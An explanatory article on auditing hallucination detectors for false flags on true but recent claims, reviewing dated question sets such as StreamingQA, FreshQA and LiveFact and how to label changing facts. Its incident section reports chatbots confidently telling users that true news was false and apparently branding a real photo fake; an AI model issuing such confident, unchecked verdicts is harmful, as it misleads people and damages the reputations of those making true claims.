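# Measuring how often hallucination detectors flag true but recent claims

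## Why a true claim can look like a hallucination when it is new

A large language model is a program that learns from a huge body of documents to write text by predicting what is likely to come next. Some of what it writes is false, and researchers call such output a *hallucination*. Older work used the word for any output that went beyond the source document, so a hallucination could even be true. Later, *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (Yang, Sun and Wan, 2023) used it more narrowly, for statements that are not factual or that the model has made up and nobody can verify. The narrower definition is more useful here.

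A *hallucination detector* takes a model's answer, or a single claim, and returns a score or verdict on whether it is false or made up. An operator can use the verdict to hold an answer back, trigger a web search, or send the text to a human checker.

Many detectors are built on a language model. A model's *parametric knowledge* is whatever it can state using only the numerical weights it learned in training, without documents or search. Its *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Later events do not change the weights, so a true claim about something that happened after the cutoff may contradict the detector's parametric knowledge, or match nothing in it, and the detector may flag the claim as a hallucination.

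Measuring how often this happens requires true claims with known dates. Several public question sets offer a starting point, because their answers carry dates or their maintainers keep them current. The best known are StreamingQA, RealTime QA and FreshQA.

### A change of chief executive

On 3 February 2026, PayPal (2026) announced that its board had appointed Enrique Lores to replace Alex Chriss as president and chief executive from 1 March. Jamie Miller, the chief financial officer, would run the company until then. Lores still held the job on 27 October 2026, according to The Business Times' *PayPal raises 2026 profit forecast as turnaround gains traction* (2026).

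Since 1 March 2026, the sentence "Enrique Lores is the CEO of PayPal" has been true and "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" has been false. The second sentence is an *outdated claim*, which means it was true before an older model's cutoff and has since become false.

A detector might rely on a model whose training data end in mid-2025. Those data would link Chriss to PayPal. They would also contain plenty about Lores, who had by then run the computer maker HP for years. The Lores sentence would therefore look like a typical hallucination that pairs a real executive with the wrong company. The detector cannot tell from the old data whether a model invented the pairing or a board of directors made it some months later, so it may flag the true sentence and pass the outdated one.

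The relevant interval is the *claim gap*, the time from the detector model's training cutoff to the date the claim became true. For the Lores sentence and a cutoff of 16 February 2026, the gap is 13 days. If the claim became true before the cutoff, the gap is negative.

Half of the PayPal story has happened in a test. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) drew on a set of facts that changed after models' cutoffs and asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, whether the Chriss sentence was accurate. The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of the pages and answered that the claim was accurate, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. By 8 August the claim had been false for months, and the announcement of the change came 13 days before Luna's cutoff of 16 February 2026.

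This single example, which the paper uses to illustrate a pattern, shows an outdated claim passing. Showing that Luna flags the Lores sentence would require a separate test.

### Flagged or passed, true or false

Every verdict on a claim falls into one of four cells, leaving aside for now the detectors that can also return "uncertain". "Positive" means that the detector flagged the claim, just as a positive medical test means that it detected the disease.

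| | Detector flags the claim | Detector passes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** ("Lores is the CEO") | False positive | True negative |
| **Claim is false** ("Chriss is the CEO") | True positive | False negative |

Two rates follow from the table, one for each row:

- False-positive rate (FPR) = true claims flagged ÷ all true claims
- Detection rate = false claims flagged ÷ all false claims

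Many papers call the detection rate *recall*. The detection rate and the false positive rate (FPR) mean little on their own, because a detector that flags every claim scores 100% on both.

Papers on detection often report recall and *precision*, the share of flagged claims that really are false, but leave out the false positive rate (FPR). Readers can usually calculate it from the other figures. Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 300 short encyclopedia-style passages, and human annotators judged 222 of them factual and 78 not. Their best detector reached a recall of 76.9% and a precision of 48.0%. It therefore flagged 60 of the 78 false passages. If those 60 were 48% of everything it flagged, it flagged 125 passages in all, and the other 65 were true. The FPR is then 65 out of 222, or about 29%, which is large enough that it should be reported directly. That figure comes from passages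 about a sample of Wikipedia entities and shouldn't be applied to news.

Some papers reverse the names of the cells in the table above. In their discussion of failures, Yang and colleagues use "false positive" for a false passage that the detector judged factual and "false negative" for a true passage that it flagged. Their precision and recall, however, follow the usual convention and treat false passages as the ones to catch. A reader who applies "false positive" from that discussion to the table will end up with the opposite error. It is safer to check whether the claim was true and whether the detector flagged it than to rely on the label.

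### Two errors from one stale fact

An old fact in the weights can cause a detector to make two kinds of error. It may flag the new truth (Lores), which raises the FPR, or pass the outdated claim (Chriss), which lowers the detection rate. Both errors come from the same out-of-date association, but one can occur without the other.

A detector that passes almost everything will pass both the Chriss sentence and the Lores sentence, so it makes only the second error, missing the outdated claim. A detector that flags every statement about who currently holds an office will flag both, which is right for the Chriss sentence but wrong for the Lores sentence. Reducing one error can easily increase the other. If an engineer lowers the threshold for flagging to catch more outdated claims, the detector will probably also flag some new claims that are true.

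The distinction also determines what a piece of evidence can support. Both of the "false positives" that Yang and colleagues print are outdated claims that the detector passed. One passage gave the National Hockey League 31 teams, although another team had joined in 2021. The other listed 13 studio albums for the band Lacrimosa, although the band had released another in 2021. The detector, which the paper calls reverse validation, turns a passage about an entity into a description, asks the model which entity fits, and flags the passage if the model gives the wrong name or none. The model can still identify the hockey league from an outdated description, so the detector doesn't flag the passage.

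The same detector also flagged true passages, but the two that the paper prints have nothing to do with recency. In one, the model answered "Max Emanuel, Elector of Bavaria" where the program expected "Maximilian II Emanuel". In the other, it answered "Jordan" instead of "History of Jordan". Both are false positives as the table defines them, but they occurred because the program required an exact match. An auditor who counted them as evidence about new facts would mistake the effect of a string-matching rule for an effect of recency. Auditors therefore need to compare new true claims with older true claims of the same kind, because only the difference between the rates at which the detector flags them can be attributed to newness.

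### How a good accuracy score hides the problem

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is badly suited to this question, although most readers look for it first. The following table uses invented numbers for a detector that checks 1,000 claims, half of them false.

| Claims (invented numbers) | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| True, older than the cutoff | 480 | 24 | 5% |
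| True, newer than the cutoff | 20 | 16 | 80% |

The detector is right about 450 false claims, 456 older true claims and 4 new true claims, so its accuracy is 91% (910 out of 1,000). Its overall FPR is 8% (40 out of 500). Both figures look good even though the detector rejects four out of five true claims about recent events. If it had judged all 20 new claims correctly, its accuracy would have risen only to 92.6%. Because the set has so few recent claims, getting all of them wrong could lower accuracy by at most two percentage points.

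If 200 of the 500 true claims are new, the same detector, flagging new and older claims at the same rates as before, flags 160 of the new ones and 15 of the 300 older ones. The overall FPR rises from 8% to 35%, and accuracy falls to 77.5%. These figures worsen only because the mix of claims has changed, and the new mix is closer to what a newsroom would give the detector.

The detector could also miss every outdated claim in the set and still have a detection rate of 90%, because it passes 50 false claims in both versions.

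Real results can mislead in the same way. One of the baselines that Yang and colleagues tested simply asked ChatGPT whether each passage contained false information. It judged all 300 passages factual. Since 222 of them were, its accuracy works out at 74%. The authors' best detector, with its 60 correct flags and 157 correct passes, comes to about 72%. On accuracy alone, then, a detector that never catches anything beats one that catches three quarters of the false passages. (The paper, sensibly, does not rank its methods on this benchmark by accuracy.)

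### Who bears the cost

The clearest public examples come from chatbots, which people use to check facts. On 3 January 2026, Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the United States had struck Venezuela and said it had captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about the news. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, quotes some of the replies. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and denied both the invasion and the capture. The version WIRED used had a training cutoff in September 2024. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also rejected the premise and suggested that reports of a capture probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios".

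These were answers to a question rather than the output of a detector. The difference is slight for the person who asked, because they submitted a true claim and were told it was false.

WIRED attributed the errors to the cutoff and called them expected behaviour. CJR disagreed, because when its partner, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR concluded that the fault lay in the software that decides, for each query, whether to search. The two accounts are compatible, since old training data can explain the wrong answer and the missing search explains why nothing corrected it. Anyone measuring such a product can therefore get opposite verdicts on the same claim within a week, depending on whether a search ran.

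Maduro's capture was not the first such case. The day after the American activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, described him as alive in a dozen instances that CBS News identified. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, made a similar finding about Perplexity's account on X. Contradictory posts were flooding X at the time, so old training data may be only part of the explanation.

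Wrongly denying a true claim harms the reader first. CJR worries that when people have seen a correct report, a confident denial persuades them that somebody has manipulated them and turns them against the accurate source. The opposite error, accepting an outdated claim, does harm that is harder to notice. A reader who is told that Chriss still runs PayPal, with a link to PayPal's own site, has little reason to look further.

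The person who made the true claim may also be harmed. In June 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California posted a photograph of National Guard members sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. Some people submitted it to ChatGPT, which told them it was fake, and people online then accused Newsom of sharing a fake image, as Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics, told MPR News (2025). This case involved a picture, and there is no sign that the newness of the event caused the error, but a hallucination detector's false flag can damage a person's reputation in the same way. For example, an author might cite a real paper that came out last month, and a detector trained before then might flag the reference as made up because it doesn't recognize the title. If an editor or examiner treats the flag as proof, the author will be accused of inventing the source, even though anyone could have looked it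 up.

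## The dated question sets: StreamingQA, RealTime QA, FreshQA and later ones

Developers often publish a model's training cutoff, which is one end of the claim gap. The other end, the date the claim became true, is harder to find because public question sets mostly record when a newspaper printed the answer, when a website posted the question, or when a maintainer last checked it. Any of these dates can approximate the missing one, and the size of the error largely determines what a set is useful for.

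Researchers built most of these sets to test whether models can answer questions, so an auditor testing a detector must first turn each question and its answer into a statement, which has its own pitfalls.

### StreamingQA: a fixed archive that ends in 2020

*StreamingQA* (2022), by Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, is the largest of the three best-known sets, with about 146,000 questions. They started from about 11 million English-language news articles published between 2007 and 2020. For each question, they picked an article, chose a date on or after its publication, and had a person or a language model write a question that the article answers. Three annotators had to agree that the question was factual, unambiguous and grammatical. The test portion has 36,378 questions, 8,758 of them written by people.

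Every question is labelled with its own date and the publication date of the article that answers it. For example, a question about what Donald Trump called his plan to speed up a COVID-19 vaccine is dated 30 May 2020. The answer, Operation Warp Speed, comes from an article published on 19 May.

The question date is artificial. For questions about recent news, the researchers drew it at random from the 30 days after the article, so it may not be a day when anyone asked the question. The article date is more useful, but it shows only that the answer was true by then. Another question, based on an article from 29 March 2010, is about the drinks company that sponsored the racing driver Mark Webber's team that year. The sponsorship could have begun a week earlier or years earlier. An auditor who treats the article date as the start of the fact will overstate the claim gap, and may count an old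 fact as new when the article date is near the cutoff.

Of the set's test questions, 20,071 are based on articles from the month before the question date, and 16,307 on articles from any time since 2007. To compare with new claims, the older articles can provide *control claims*, which are true claims of the same kind whose truth did not change across the cutoff.

The test questions all date from 2020, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in the PayPal example, has a cutoff in February 2026. For such a model, every claim gap is negative by at least five years, so a low FPR would show only that the detector rarely flags true claims about old news. The set is static, so it will not gain newer questions.

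StreamingQA is still the best of the sets for testing whether a missing year of news raises a detector's FPR. Liška and colleagues trained one language model on news up to the end of 2019 and another with the same design on news up to the end of 2020. An auditor could build the same detector on both and give them the same true claims from 2020. Since the claims and the method stay fixed, a higher FPR with the older model would suggest that the missing news was the cause. But these models have only 448 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, so detectors built on them may err for many other reasons.

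### RealTime QA: thirty quiz questions a week

For *REALTIME QA*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) collected questions every week from the news quizzes that CNN, USA Today and The Week publish, about ten from each, and posted them on a website at 3 a.m. GMT on Saturday. The first year of live testing, from 17 June 2022 to 2 June 2023, produced 1,470 questions. The researchers also released 2,886 earlier ones.

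RealTime QA has the best dates of the three for an audit. Each quiz covers the past week's news, so the posting date usually falls within days of the event. An error of a few days hardly matters when the claim gap runs to months.

Kasai and colleagues estimate that 10% to 12% of the questions in RealTime QA need no recent information. For example, one quiz noted that Microsoft had retired Internet Explorer that week and asked what year the browser first appeared, a fact that is decades old. An auditor who counts this as a new claim will make the detector look better than it is. Someone has to read the questions and remove these, but the effort is worthwhile because the removed questions make good control claims from the same quizzes.

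The quizzes are multiple-choice, so each question comes with wrong answers that a quiz editor thought plausible. An auditor therefore gets a true claim and several false ones about the same event, and can measure the FPR and the detection rate on matched claims.

Some of the true answers can be guessed, however. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, picked the right option 44.9% of the time with no access to the news, and matched the expected wording 15.3% of the time when it had to produce the answer itself. A detector may well leave an unsurprising new fact unflagged for the same reason GPT-3 could guess it. The false positive rate from a news quiz therefore depends partly on how surprising that week's news was.

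RealTime QA's answer key is good but not perfect. When the researchers answered 300 of the questions using Google, their answers matched the key on 96.7%, or all but ten. The answers can also go out of date, because RealTime QA adds new questions instead of revising old ones. For example, a baseball player's home run count from June 2022 can be used to check a test claim only if the claim states the date.

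Timing also matters for an *evidence-based detector*, which checks a claim against documents, a database or the web. GPT-3 with Google results did well on the quizzes when the search ran within about 24 hours of their release, and markedly worse when it ran later. An auditor who reuses the 2022 questions with a live search in 2026 is therefore running a different test from the original.

It is unclear whether the weekly series continues. The paper's record ends in June 2023, with a promise to continue. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RealTime QA*, an archive of results, lists 7,877 items but doesn't give the date of the last question. The archive covers both multiple-choice and free-text answers and may count many questions twice, so readers cannot infer from the total when the series stopped. The same page reports no identifiable licence for the data, which matters to anyone who wants to publish claims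 derived from it.

### FreshQA: fixed questions with changing answers

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, kept the questions fixed and let the answers change. Language researchers and paid freelancers wrote the 600 questions of FreshQA, 500 for testing and 100 for development. The authors, mostly at Google, sorted them into four categories of equal size:

| Category | How often the answer changes | Example | Answer in 2023 |
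|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Almost never | Has Virginia Woolf's novel about the Ramsay family entered the US public domain? | Yes, in 2023 |
| Slow-changing | Over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? | Five |
| Fast-changing | Within a year or less | What is Brad Pitt's most recent film as an actor? | *Babylon* |
| False-premise | The question rests on an error | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? | He was not allowed to play |

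It is tempting to treat the fast-changing questions as the new facts and the never-changing ones as the controls. That would be a mistake, because the categories describe how often an answer changes and an audit needs to know when it last did. The Woolf question shows the problem. Its answer will never change again, but it became "yes" in 2023, after the September 2021 cutoff of the ChatGPT version that Vu and colleagues tested. For that model, "*To the Lighthouse* is in the US public domain" was a new truth with a claim gap of more than a year. (A model that knew the copyright rules could have worked it out.)

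Outdated knowledge can also give the right answer to a fast-changing question. Vu and colleagues point out that *Succession* had won the most recent Emmy for outstanding drama series and had also won in 2020. A model trained in 2021 could therefore name the latest winner correctly, and a detector built on it would probably pass the true claim even though the model's training data predates the later win.

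The paper also splits its results by whether a question concerns knowledge from before 2022 or from 2022 onward, which allows a rough count of the mismatch. The published percentages imply that 141 of the 376 test questions with valid premises fall before 2022, but only 126 are never-changing, so at least 15 slow- or fast-changing questions must have had answers from before 2022.

FreshQA's annotators recorded the year in which each answer last changed, but a year is often too coarse to tell whether the change came before or after a model's cutoff. For example, PayPal's change of chief executive and Luna's cutoff both fall in 2026.

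#### What strict and relaxed grades mean for a detector

Vu and colleagues graded each model answer in two ways. Under *Relaxed*, an answer counts as correct if its main point is correct, even if it contains an outdated or invented detail that does not affect that point. Under *Strict*, every fact in the answer must be accurate and current. GPT-4 scored 46.4% under Relaxed and 28.6% under Strict. Two authors independently graded 100 answers and agreed on 99% of them under Relaxed and 96% under Strict.

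An auditor reusing graded answers as test material should take the true ones from the Strict column. Under Relaxed grading, an answer that names the right film but invents its release date counts as correct. A detector would be right to flag that answer, but an audit based on Relaxed grades would record a false positive.

Both modes give credit only for a confident, definite answer, so a refusal counts as wrong even though it contains no false claim. GPT-4 refused to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions. If every failed answer were labeled a "hallucination", the set would include many refusals, and the detection rate would mean very little.

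#### Does FreshQA still receive updates?

FreshQA excludes questions whose answers change more than once a week and gives each remaining question a date for its next review. On the project's page, FreshLLMs, the maintainers promise updates "weekly or upon request". A later copy of that page, saved by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms on 9 May 2025, lists 54 dated versions from 26 February 2024 to 6 May 2025, with the next due on 13 May. The maintainers mostly kept to the schedule, though they released nothing for almost seven weeks between 18 December 2024 and 3 February 2025. There is no confirmed version after 6 May 2025.

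These old versions may be the most valuable part of FreshQA for an audit. An auditor can compare consecutive versions to find the week in which FreshQA's answer changed, which is far more precise than the recorded year. The comparison also provides the old answer, which the auditor can use to test a detector on an outdated claim. However, the maintainers may have updated the answer some time after the event.

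Even so, the last confirmed version of FreshQA, from May 2025, predates the cutoffs of many current models. LiveFact's paper gives August 2025 as the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, so this version contains no new facts for a detector built on that model. An auditor could keep the 600 questions and look up the current answers, which would take a few days and is probably the easiest way to get a current test.

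### Sets that refresh, generate or compute their answers

Updating answers by hand is tedious, and several later projects automate it.

PAT-Questions (2024) refreshes the answers to questions about the present from a knowledge base, a database that stores facts in a structured form. This is useful for an audit because a knowledge base can store a fact's start date alongside the fact. However, *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks of this kind can only cover what a structured source already holds.

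In *DynaQuest*, Lin, Li and Ng compare successive versions of Wikipedia infoboxes, the panels of basic facts beside many articles. Each change can supply both an outdated claim and its true replacement. But the comparison only shows when the infobox was edited. The editor may have corrected an error or added something that happened years earlier, so a changed value is not necessarily a recent fact.

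OKBench generates its questions automatically from daily news, so it doesn't have to wait for people to write them. Hugging Face hosts a similar dataset with questions from this summer, LiveQA, made by the search company You.com. Each question comes with an answer, a source link and a timestamp. One question is which city has LG Energy Solution's new US battery plant. The answer is Lansing, Michigan, and the source article is dated 18 August 2026.

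That timestamp is later than the training cutoff of any model released before that day, but the fact itself may be older than the cutoff. A company settles the location of a factory well before it opens, so a model with an older cutoff could have been trained on reports about the Lansing site published during construction. Generated questions have the same problem as StreamingQA, and fewer people check for it. An auditor should search for the earliest report of each fact before calling it new.

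#### RT-QA computes the answer during the test

Zhou and colleagues go furthest in keeping answers current. Their benchmark, RT-QA, stores a short program with each question instead of an answer. When the test is run, the program calculates the dates that terms like "yesterday" or "this month" refer to and extracts the answer from a website. The questions are in Chinese and cover 12 areas, including weather, finance and sport. The paper reports 320 questions, although its breakdowns by difficulty and by subject each total 322.

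A language model wrote the programs and people checked them. During the formal test, from 10 to 15 January 2026, about 5% of the programs needed repair because a website had changed, and an automated repair tool fixed all of them. A program that returns a wrong answer without crashing is more dangerous for an audit than one that crashes, because the error is harder to notice and enters the answer key. The paper includes an example showing one program's results on two consecutive days. Both results describe performances at Beijing's National Centre for the Performing Arts on 1 November 2025, but one lists three performances and the other lists none, so at least one must be wrong or misdated.

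RT-QA suits only evidence-based detectors. A *closed-book detector*, which relies on a model's parametric knowledge or internal signals, has no access to the average temperature in Beijing over the past three days, so a false positive on a true figure would be unsurprising. RT-QA could show whether a detector with web access finds fresh evidence, but measuring the detection rate would require adding false claims. Its published scores, at best about 46%, measure how often models answered correctly.

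### LiveFact: real, fake and ambiguous claims

*LiveFact* comes closest to what an audit needs because its items are already claims. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 737 world news events from November 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini write claims about each event and label them real, fake or ambiguous. They then reviewed every claim themselves at least three times. The November set holds 4,392 claims, split almost evenly among the three labels, and a December set adds 4,222.

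One event involved three Chinese astronauts in orbit. The real claim reports that debris had damaged their return capsule and that China was preparing an uncrewed rescue craft. The fake claim cites a leaked bulletin about emergency oxygen running low. The ambiguous claim attributes a 45-minute delay in the rescue craft's docking to a hidden motive that outsiders could not confirm.

Each claim comes with evidence at three cutoffs: three days before the headline date, the date itself, and three days after. For copyright reasons, the dataset stores the titles, outlets and publication times of web pages but not the articles. Xu and colleagues score verdicts in two ways. *Classification mode* uses the claim's final status. *Inference mode* uses the status that the evidence so far can support, so a claim that later proves real counts as ambiguous until it is confirmed. Three days before the headline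 date, 3,698 of the 4,392 November claims are ambiguous by this standard, and only 346 are real.

The obvious test for an audit of true but recent claims would combine the real claims, the earliest evidence and the final labels, so that the detector faces a true statement about an event its evidence does not yet cover. Xu and colleagues ran this combination, which they call a "Hallucination Stress Test", and GPT-5.2 reached an accuracy of 47.6%. That figure pools all three labels, so it doesn't show how many real claims the model called fake.

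The detailed error count in the paper has the opposite limitation. It covers GPT-5.2 in inference mode, with evidence up to the headline date, and only on the 1,390 claims that were fake:

| GPT-5.2's verdict on fake claims | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 1,157 | 83.2% |
| Ambiguous | 147 | 10.6% |
| No output | 83 | 6.0% |
| Real | 3 | 0.2% |

This is a detection rate of about 83%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model errs through caution, since it almost never accepts a fake claim as real. They may be right, but a model that is quick to call claims fake would also produce this table. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the model's verdicts on the real claims.

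The published totals don't show how many real claims GPT-5.2 called fake. Its overall accuracy in the same setting was 76.25%, or about 3,349 correct verdicts. Subtracting the 1,157 correct verdicts on fake claims leaves about 2,192 correct verdicts on the 1,404 real and 1,598 ambiguous claims, and therefore about 810 errors. The number of real claims called fake could be anywhere from zero to about 810. The paper also plots confusion matrices, which are grids that count every combination of label and verdict, but its discussion of them gives no rate for real claims called fake. An auditor should start with those grids or the underlying verdicts.

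Each claim comes with a short background note on the people and organisations involved, which would affect the rate even with full counts. The notes give the detector facts that a model with outdated knowledge would get wrong, such as that Donald Trump is the current US president. The model that wrote them also had access to the later evidence, so a note may hint at what happened. An audit should run the claims without the notes.

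The fake claims may also be too easy to detect. The prompt instructed o4-mini to invent details such as false numbers and fake quotes, and a leaked bulletin is a familiar sign of a made-up story. A detector could do well by picking up on these signs of style, which are absent from an outdated claim such as "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal".

LiveFact also goes out of date. Its events from late 2025 happened after GPT-5.2's August cutoff but before Luna's cutoff. Xu and colleagues plan monthly updates, and the latest confirmed set is for December 2025.

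### The nearest thing to a detector audit

A literature search found no study that ran a hallucination detector on FreshQA, RealTime QA or StreamingQA and reported how often the detector flagged true answers.

FreshQA's automatic grader, FreshEval, prompts a language model to judge answers and agreed with human graders about 96% of the time. This doesn't show how well a hallucination detector would perform, because FreshEval uses the correct answers from the dataset's spreadsheet, which a detector in use wouldn't have. The agreement rate also combines correct answers marked wrong with wrong answers marked correct, so it doesn't give an FPR.

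In one experiment, Vu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, search results for each FreshQA question. They then added an instruction to check whether the question had a valid premise before answering. This makes the model look for falsehoods, much as a detector does. The scores below use Strict grading.

| Questions | Correct without the instruction | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
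| False premise | 36.3% | 59.7% |
| Valid premise, knowledge from before 2022 | 71.6% | 36.2% |
| Valid premise, knowledge since 2022 | 57.0% | 21.7% |

The instruction helped on questions with false premises but sharply reduced accuracy on those with valid ones. Accuracy fell by about 35 percentage points for both older and newer knowledge. As a share of the questions the model had previously answered correctly, the loss was larger for newer knowledge (62%, against 49% for older), so the comparison depends on whether the drop is measured in absolute or relative terms. With the same instruction, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 3.6 points on older knowledge and 2.5 points on newer.

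These results don't give an FPR, because the grades apply to answers and GPT-3.5 may have failed some valid questions for reasons other than rejecting the premise. The model also had search results, so the experiment has no bearing on closed-book detectors. It does give a reason to include control claims, because if Vu and colleagues had looked only at the newer questions, the fall from 57.0% to 21.7% would have looked like a problem with recent facts.

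### Choosing a set

No question set in the table below can be used as is to audit detectors for a model with a 2026 cutoff. The most practical starting point is probably a set of recent news questions, with an independent check on when each fact became true, plus FreshQA's questions with newly researched answers.

| Set | Source | Update method | Dates recorded | Latest known update | Use in an audit |
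|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingQA | News articles, 2007–2020 | None | Article date, artificial question date | Test questions end in 2020 | Old or specially trained models |
| RealTime QA | Weekly news quizzes | New questions each week | Posting date | June 2023 confirmed; later status unclear | Well-dated claims with plausible false alternatives |
| FreshQA | Researchers and freelancers | People revise the answers | Year of last change, next review date, version date | 6 May 2025 | Changed answers, found by comparing versions |
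| PAT-Questions | Questions about the present | Refresh from a knowledge base | Depends on the knowledge base | 2024 paper | Facts that structured sources cover |
| DynaQuest | Wikipedia infoboxes | Comparison of page versions | Version dates | None confirmed | Pairs of outdated and current values |
| OKBench | Daily news | Automatic generation | News date | 2025 paper | Fresh claims, after checking when each fact began |
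| LiveQA | News articles | New items from news | Article timestamp | August 2026 | Claims newer than most cutoffs, after the same check |
| RT-QA | Websites, in Chinese | Program computes the answer | Time of the test | January 2026 | Detectors with live web access |
| LiveFact | World news events | New claims each month (planned) | Headline date, evidence dates | December 2025 | Ready-made true and false claims, without the background notes |

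## Gold labels for facts that change

An audit compares each of a detector's verdicts with a *gold label*, the auditor's record of whether the claim is true. For a claim about who runs a company, the label is right only until the chief executive changes. If nobody updates it after that, the audit counts correct verdicts as errors, and the results don't show that the label is out of date.

### What to record for each claim

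A label of "true" or "false" is not enough for a claim that can become outdated. The table below gives a fuller record for the claim about PayPal's new chief executive.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim text | Enrique Lores is the CEO of PayPal |
| Validity interval | From 1 March 2026, no known end |
| As-of date | 27 October 2026 |
| First announcement | 3 February 2026 |
| Source and archived copy | PayPal's press release and a later news report, each saved with the time of capture |
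| Next check | 27 November 2026, or the day of the test if that comes sooner |

The *validity interval* is the period during which the claim is true. The *as-of date* is the date for which the auditor vouches for the label. The record needs both, because an interval with no end date may only mean that nobody has checked recently. The press release can't supply the as-of date here because it announced a plan, and only a later source can confirm that Lores took the job and still has it.

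A claim can also be true during more than one period. Wikidata, the volunteer-edited database of facts, has two "spouse" statements linking Elizabeth Taylor to Richard Burton, each with its own start and end time. *Discovering Implicational Knowledge in Wikidata* (2019), which gives this example, also notes that editors mark a statement as "deprecated" when it is invalid, not merely outdated. An auditor can therefore find outdated claims by selecting statements with an end time and excluding deprecated ones.

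The archived copy matters because web pages change while keeping their address and often their date. *ForecastGym* (2026), a test of forecasting programs, describes a preview of a game that a website later rewrites into a report of the result. The page keeps its earlier date, so the result seems to have been public before the game. An archived copy with its time of capture avoids this problem because its contents must have existed by that time.

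*EverydayBench* (2026) gives an idea of how quickly live pages stop supporting a claim. Its developers saved an AI agent's output on 77 everyday web tasks and judged it against the live web three times. The mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days, as prices, review counts and available dates changed. These scores don't measure how quickly news facts go out of date, but an auditor who saves only links should expect some of the linked pages to stop supporting the labels within a month.

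### Event, announcement and publication

The PayPal case has three dates that are easy to confuse. The company announced the appointment on 3 February, Estrada (2026) wrote about it in Fortune on 4 February, and Lores started on 1 March.

The claim "Enrique Lores is the CEO of PayPal" became true only on his start date. An auditor who used the date of the Fortune article instead would label it true 25 days too early, while Jamie Miller was interim chief executive. A detector that flagged the claim in mid-February would be right, but the audit would record a false positive. The claim that his predecessor, Alex Chriss, is the CEO was also false by then, so one validity interval can end before the next begins.

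The announcement date helps show whether a model's training data could include news of the change. GPT-5.6 Luna's cutoff of 16 February fell between the announcement and Lores's first day, so the claim gap is positive, but the training data may contain news of the appointment. If a detector built on Luna does not flag the claim, that may be why, and the result shows little about how the detector treats facts absent from the training data.

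One announcement can also contain several changes with different start dates. In the same press release, PayPal named David Dorman chair of its board, effective immediately, a post Lores had held since July 2024. For Luna, "David Dorman chairs PayPal's board" is an old truth with a claim gap of minus 13 days, while the claim about Lores is a new truth.

As with StreamingQA's articles, the announcement was made no later than the publication date but may have been made earlier. The same is true of the event if the article describes something that has already happened.

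### How Walters and colleagues built their facts

Walters and colleagues used a set of changed facts from six domains in *Retrieved but Not Read*. This set is the most useful model for an auditor because a program extracts each old and new value from a named source, and other people can rerun the program.

| Domain | Type of change | Main source | Second source | Kept, of candidates screened | Used in the test | Controls |
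|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug labels | New clause in a revised label | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) labels | None | 112 of 318 | 62 | 34 |
| Finance | Quarterly revenue, stock listings, ticker symbols | Filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | None | 1,444 of 2,273 | 52 | 0 |
| Sports | Athletes' transfers | Wikipedia | Wikidata | 212 of 959 | 47 | 39 |
| People | Deaths | Wikipedia | Wikidata | 3,473 of 6,409 | 43 | 47 |
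| Company officers | Changes at S&P 500 firms | SEC filings | None | 20 of 652 | 13 | 0 |
| Chemicals | New cancer-risk classification | Lists from US and international agencies | Fixed reference table | 8 of 8 | 8 | 0 |

For each drug, the program reads the part of the label that lists recent major changes, which gives the section and month of each revision. It then compares the current section, sentence by sentence, with the last archived version from before the cutoff. A clause that appears only in the current version counts as a new fact, and a clause that appears in both serves as a control. A language model rewrites each clause as a single claim. The researchers reviewed every rewrite by hand and removed claims that a model could answer from standard medical knowledge.

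Walters and colleagues then filtered the changes by date. They tested several models and used the latest cutoff any developer had reported, 16 February 2026, as the threshold for all of them. They dropped every change that took effect on or before that day, and every change announced before 1 February. The second rule removed most stock listings and ticker changes, because companies usually announce these well in advance.

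In some domains, the program then looks for a second source. It checks transfers and deaths against Wikidata and chemicals against a fixed table. For drug labels and company filings, the researchers treat the document itself as the authority, which is reasonable when the claim is about what the document contains.

Controls come from the same kinds of source. The sports controls are players who have been at one club since March 2024 or earlier, matched to the transferred players by league tier, time at the club and prominence. The controls for the deaths are living people matched by prominence.

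Walters and colleagues tested 233 changed facts and withdrew eight after review, leaving 225. Four had malformed old or new values, two gave a name that nobody could match to a single person, and two had unreliable evidence for the true answer. The eight had passed every automatic check and made up 3.4% of the set, which is a good reason to read each item before a test.

The filter allows changes announced from 1 to 16 February, such as PayPal's, even though a model with the latest cutoff could have read about them. An auditor who copies the method should close this gap by using 16 February for both rules. Some new facts would still be guessable. Luna gave the current answer to 24 of 103 open questions (23.3%) without any search.

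The chemical and company-officer domains are each too small to give a reliable false-positive rate (FPR). With 8 claims, a single verdict changes the FPR by 12.5 percentage points. If a detector flagged none of the 8, its true FPR on such claims could still be as high as 31% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). If it flagged none of 13, the limit would be 21%. Walters and colleagues acknowledge that both domains are underpowered.

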